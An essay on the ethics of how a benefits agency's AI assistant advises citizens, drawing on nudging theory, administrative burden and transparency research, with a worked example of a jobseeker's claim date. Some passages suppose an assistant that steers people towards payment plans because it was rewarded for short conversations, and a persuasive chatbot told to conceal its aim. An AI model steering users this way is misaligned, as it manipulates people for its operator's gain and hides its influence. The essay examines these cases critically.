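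A further argument, this one practical, goes back to John Stuart Mill. People usually care more about their own welfare than officials do and know more about their own circumstances. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, grants that people care most about themselves but points out that they often don't know enough to act in their own interest. Both points apply to the jobseeker. He knows how long his savings will last and how much help his mother needs, and the agency doesn't. But he has probably never heard of the rule that makes his claim date worth 420 euros.

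### Every answer has an order

Lichtenberg retells the story of William Simon, an American lawyer who tried to give a client nothing but information. The client, Mrs. Jones, was a housekeeper in her sixties charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. She could accept a plea deal, which would give her a criminal record that she could apply to have sealed after a year. Simon refused to choose for her. He went through the points in favour of the deal, then the points against, and ended by saying that it would probably do her no practical harm but "wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse. A more experienced lawyer then took her through the same considerations, but left the disadvantages of a trial until last, said slightly more about the remote possibility of jail, and did not mention total justice, and she accepted the deal.

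Neither lawyer lied to her or hid an option. The second changed several things at once and had visibly been astonished by her decision, so the story can't show how much the order alone mattered. But it does support Lichtenberg's conclusion that advisers can hardly ever inform people without also influencing them. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016) argues that government officials cannot avoid nudging either, because every website, form and ballot has some design that affects what people choose. On this view, no assistant can merely inform, and an agency might as well choose its influence deliberately.

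Hausman and Welch accept that some influence is unavoidable and therefore permissible, but they object to planning it because doing so "imposes the will of one agent on another". Lichtenberg finds "imposes" too strong for something a person can ignore, and thinks the benefits of a nudge can outweigh its drawbacks. She adds that if governments don't nudge people, companies with worse motives will.

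But Lichtenberg is defending influence meant to benefit the person being influenced, and she notes that people who impose their will on others usually do it for their own benefit. Even though every answer has to have some order, her defence does not justify an agency that puts instalments first because it wants to keep the 900 euros. Sunstein's does not either, since he thinks designers can at least aim for some kinds of neutrality, such as neutrality between men and women or across political views.

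The objection also overstates how much influence is unavoidable. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that wordings that reliably change people's choices are hard to find, and that many equivalent wordings produce much the same result. The pension experiment gives this some support, since few wording changes other than the breakeven explanation made much difference. An agency may be unable to write a perfectly neutral reply, but it can avoid wordings that strongly influence people's choices.

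Koralus also denies that every arrangement counts as design. Many old cities grew up without a planner, and it would be odd to conclude from their streets that urban planning is inevitable. This distinction is harder to apply to a generative assistant because it may develop nudges that nobody designed, a risk that *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* describes. Suppose an agency rewards its assistant for ending conversations quickly, and the assistant comes to recommend payment plans as a result. Nobody chose that influence, yet it serves the adviser, and the agency would pass a test based only on intention.

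If an audit shows that the assistant favours repayment and the agency doesn't change it, the agency has made a decision. It could instead order the options for a reason that a citizen would accept, such as which one expires soonest. The review would then come first in the reply about the overpayment letter, because it has a 30-day deadline. A random order would stop the replies from favouring one option overall, but it would still push two people with the same letter in different directions.

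### Help people get what the law allows

An even-handed answer can leave people no better off than before they asked. *Administrative Burden* (Herd and Moynihan, 2018) describes three costs of dealing with the state: finding out what exists (learning costs), filling in forms and supplying proof (compliance costs), and putting up with stress or stigma (psychological costs). These burdens fall hardest on people with the least money, education and help. Nearly everyone entitled to an American Social Security pension takes it, but the book puts take-up at about 65% for food aid and between 30% and 60% for unemployment insurance.

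Some of those people may have decided the benefit wasn't worth having, so the gap does not measure burden alone. Experiments give better evidence. In one that Herd and Moynihan cite, helping families complete the long form for student aid raised college enrolment by 29%.

Herd and Moynihan also argue that burdens are often deliberate. Officials or politicians who cannot abolish a right can make it tiresome to use. *Administrative burden*, an earlier article on the same idea, calls this "hidden politics". If a form was made difficult on purpose, an assistant that neutrally recites its requirements helps carry out that policy. The claimant-side answer is for the state to do more of the work itself. Their example is income tax. The IRS already holds enough information to work out the bill for an estimated 40% of American taxpayers, who would only have to confirm it. Similarly, the jobseeker's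 agency could use payroll records to spot the wage due on 28 June and warn him about the date.

Taking his side in this sense need not breach the neutrality duty. The legislature has decided that carers deserve lighter conditions, so an assistant that helps him ask for them is only helping to carry out the law. German agencies must already promote citizens' interests in much the same way.

The approach has limits, though. Herd and Moynihan would reduce burdens only as far as values such as cost and programme integrity allow. An assistant may explain how to prove that he cares for his mother, but it must not suggest that he overstate how many days he does so. It also can't assume that he wants more money, because he may prefer spending two months of savings to reporting to an office every fortnight. When the facts are in dispute, as with the 900 euros, an agency cannot convincingly argue the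 citizen's case and then decide it.

### Nudge openly towards the law's goals

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Sunstein popularised nudging in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They wanted to make people better off by their own judgement without taking any option away. Sunstein's favourite comparison is satellite navigation, which suggests a route and lets the driver ignore it. In Verfassungsblog's *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), he adds that government officials must justify their nudges, pursue legitimate ends and be open to public scrutiny. A rule that counted every silent voter as a supporter of the current leader would fail these tests, even if people could opt out.

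The democratic argument for extending this to public advice is that if a legislature may fine people for paying tax late, it can surely let an assistant encourage them to pay on time. Many people seem to agree. In a survey of 952 Swedes and Americans described by Sunstein, over 80% in both countries accepted a government message telling taxpayers that paying is the right thing to do. But fewer than half of the Americans accepted opt-out organ donation or an opt-out climate fee on air fares. Sunstein suspects that people dislike officials using their inertia against them. If so, the "Set up my payment plan" button is likely to be less popular than a plain reminder.

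Critics reply that the goal may be the state's and not the citizen's. Crooked Timber's *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) argues that governments enrol workers in pensions because the state prefers not to let old people die in poverty, and that they need political cover, so they offer an opt-out few will use. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, is less worried by nudges that help people do what they already want than by nudges towards something that benefits society, perhaps at their expense. A reminder that tax is due next week helps somebody who meant to pay avoid a penalty. Urging the jobseeker to take the first job on offer may save public money but make him miss a better one in the autumn.

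Using people's own judgement as the standard does not fully solve this. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that, according to behavioural economics itself, people have no stable ranking of their options. The nudge may therefore help create the preference that supposedly justifies it.

The law's goals can also conflict. Jobseeker's benefit exists both to keep people out of poverty and to get them back to work. An assistant that stressed the first goal would encourage the man to claim, while one that stressed the second might put him off by talking about appointments and penalties. Either could cite the legislature in support, so whoever writes the instructions would have to choose between the goals, and that choice could reintroduce a policy preference that the law does not contain.

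Hausman and Welch's deeper objection is that a nudge can reduce people's autonomy, which they define as control over one's own evaluations and deliberation, even though it leaves them free to choose otherwise. They imagine a government that flashes subliminal messages on television telling people to brush their teeth. This could threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts, because the driver knows what is happening and decides to comply. According to Gingerich (2015), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron also sees "an element of insult" in nudging.

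They do not object to interventions such as cooling-off periods and questions that people have to answer, which can counteract poor decisions without favouring an option. For example, a payment-plan form could first ask, "Do you agree that you owe this money?", with "yes", "no" and "not sure" as equally prominent answers. Koralus goes further and wants AI systems to ask people questions that help them think, instead of guiding them to an outcome. Such an assistant might ask the jobseeker how long he could manage without an income.

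### Does it help to tell people?

The usual answer to these critics is disclosure. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that nudges worked no worse when people knew about them. In most of the analysis, disclosed nudges did somewhat better, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only studies that also had a group without a nudge. The evidence is narrow, since 88% of the results concerned defaults and only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or online survey. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, challenges the conclusion that transparency makes no difference, on methodological grounds.

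Chatbots that argue for something seem to behave differently from default chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that promoted one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been fairly persuasive, and measured support on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

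| What people saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A label stating that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label had no measurable effect on persuasion, probably because at least 98% of people knew they had talked to an AI even without it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for written messages. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required a disclosure like the label, telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The fuller notice halved the chatbot's persuasive effect. It also made people think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, so an agency that nudges openly may lose some trust.

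The fuller notice was unusually frank, quoting the actual instructions, including the one to hide the persuasive aim. A more ordinary warning had little effect in the bookshop experiment. Findings about political opinions may also not apply to benefit claims, since someone who needs 600 euros a month may read a notice less carefully.

Disclosure therefore only partly answers the critics. Half of the chatbot's influence remained after people had read exactly what it was meant to do. When a disclosed default works as well as a hidden one, people may approve of it or may be unable to resist it, and the results don't show which. Hausman and Welch could accept the default only if people approve of it.

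Bovens also requires that a watchful person be able to spot each nudge, as a cafeteria customer can see that the fruit comes first. It isn't enough for a government to announce that it uses nudges. This requirement is hard for an assistant to meet, because a jobseeker can see the order of the options in its reply but not whether somebody chose that order, what the reply left out or what his neighbour was told. Publishing the assistant's standing instructions would help people spot deliberate nudges, but not those that no one wrote down.

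### Leave advice to somebody with nothing to gain

Perhaps an agency shouldn't advise the jobseeker if it saves 420 euros when he claims on the wrong day. Britain applies a version of this idea to private pensions. Pension Wise, a free service launched in 2015, guides people aged 50 or over who have a pot of pension savings. Its specialists explain the ways to take the money and how each is taxed, but they don't recommend one or sell anything. Since June 2022, pension providers have had to offer to book an appointment when a customer wants to start using the savings. The law therefore nudges people towards a service that gains nothing from their choice.

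The Money and Pensions Service, a public body set up under a 2018 Act, runs Pension Wise with money from levies on the financial industry. This makes Pension Wise independent of the firms that hold the savings. It is less independent of government, because its sponsor is the Department for Work and Pensions, which also pays most benefits. The model would need changing before it could be used to advise on a dispute with that department.

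In 2018 the government announced, in DWP's *Citizens Advice to provide support to Universal Credit claimants*, that it would pay the charity Citizens Advice to help people claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age who are out of work or on low pay. The service was later called Help to Claim. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 11th March 2024* (2024), a record of parliamentary business, gives its planned funding as up to £38 million for two years.

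Many welfare advisers were unhappy with the announcement. The welfare rights author Neil Bateman wrote in the rightsnet forum thread *Citizens Advice to provide Universal Support from April 2019* (2018) that people in trouble with the law want an independent advocate, and that the department's money risked tainting the whole charity. Mike Hughes, an adviser at Salford City Council, raised the jobseeker's problem when he asked what would happen if an impartial adviser saw that today was a bad day to claim because of when the person's income would come in. Citizens Advice replied that the agreement did not compromise its impartiality or stop it from criticising Universal Credit in public. But the department would not release the agreement, so outsiders could not check this.

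These fears predate the service. According to DWP's later staff guidance, *Help to Claim*, advisers check that Universal Credit is the right benefit, explain the commitments that claimants take on, and help them ask for easier work conditions. DWP pays for this independent advice only until the first full correct payment, and the scheme does not cover help with challenging a decision after that. Citizens Advice may still use other funds to help with disputes.

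Some people also avoid the approved adviser. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, quotes an organisation whose clients, largely Asian women, do not use Help to Claim because they worry about cultural barriers. The report recommends that the department consider funding other providers too.

Making an assistant independent of the agency doesn't determine how it should advise. It could only list the citizen's options, or it could try to get them as much money as possible. It would also need a supplier and a funder, either of which might have interests of its own. And people will keep taking their first question to the agency, if only because the agency sent the letter they are asking about. The case for independent advice is therefore strongest for disputes over money and much weaker for questions about which form to use.

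### What the jobseeker would hear

| Approach | Claim date | Work conditions | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform only | What he would get if he claimed on 20 June or on 29 June | His duties, the penalty and the easier terms for carers | None |
| Claimant's side | The same, with a reminder on 29 June | The same, with help to request easier terms | Claim on 29 June, if he wants the benefit |
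| Law's goals | The same | The same, with a statement that the law wants him to find work | Start applying for jobs now |
| Independent advice | The rule, and a contact who can check his dates | The rules, and the same contact | None from the agency |

The replies differ mainly in the last column and are otherwise similar, because none of the approaches allows the agency to hide an option. Hausman and Welch want people to decide on the facts, and he cannot do that without knowing about the better date. Sunstein's conditions rule out nudges that work by concealment. Herd and Moynihan would regard his ignorance as a burden the state should remove. Supporters of independent advice distrust the agency because it might keep quiet. All of them would also have the assistant tell him that he may decide not to claim, and that he could lose a month's payment if he misses an appointment.

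The case is harder if he replies, "Fine, I'll claim today." An assistant that only informs has already given him both dates and could open the form. One on his side would warn him before opening the form that he is about to lose 420 euros. An assistant that promotes the law's goals could do the same, because he can look for work during the nine days whether or not he has claimed. Even a strict believer in neutrality could accept a form on which he has to confirm the date, with both amounts shown beside it.
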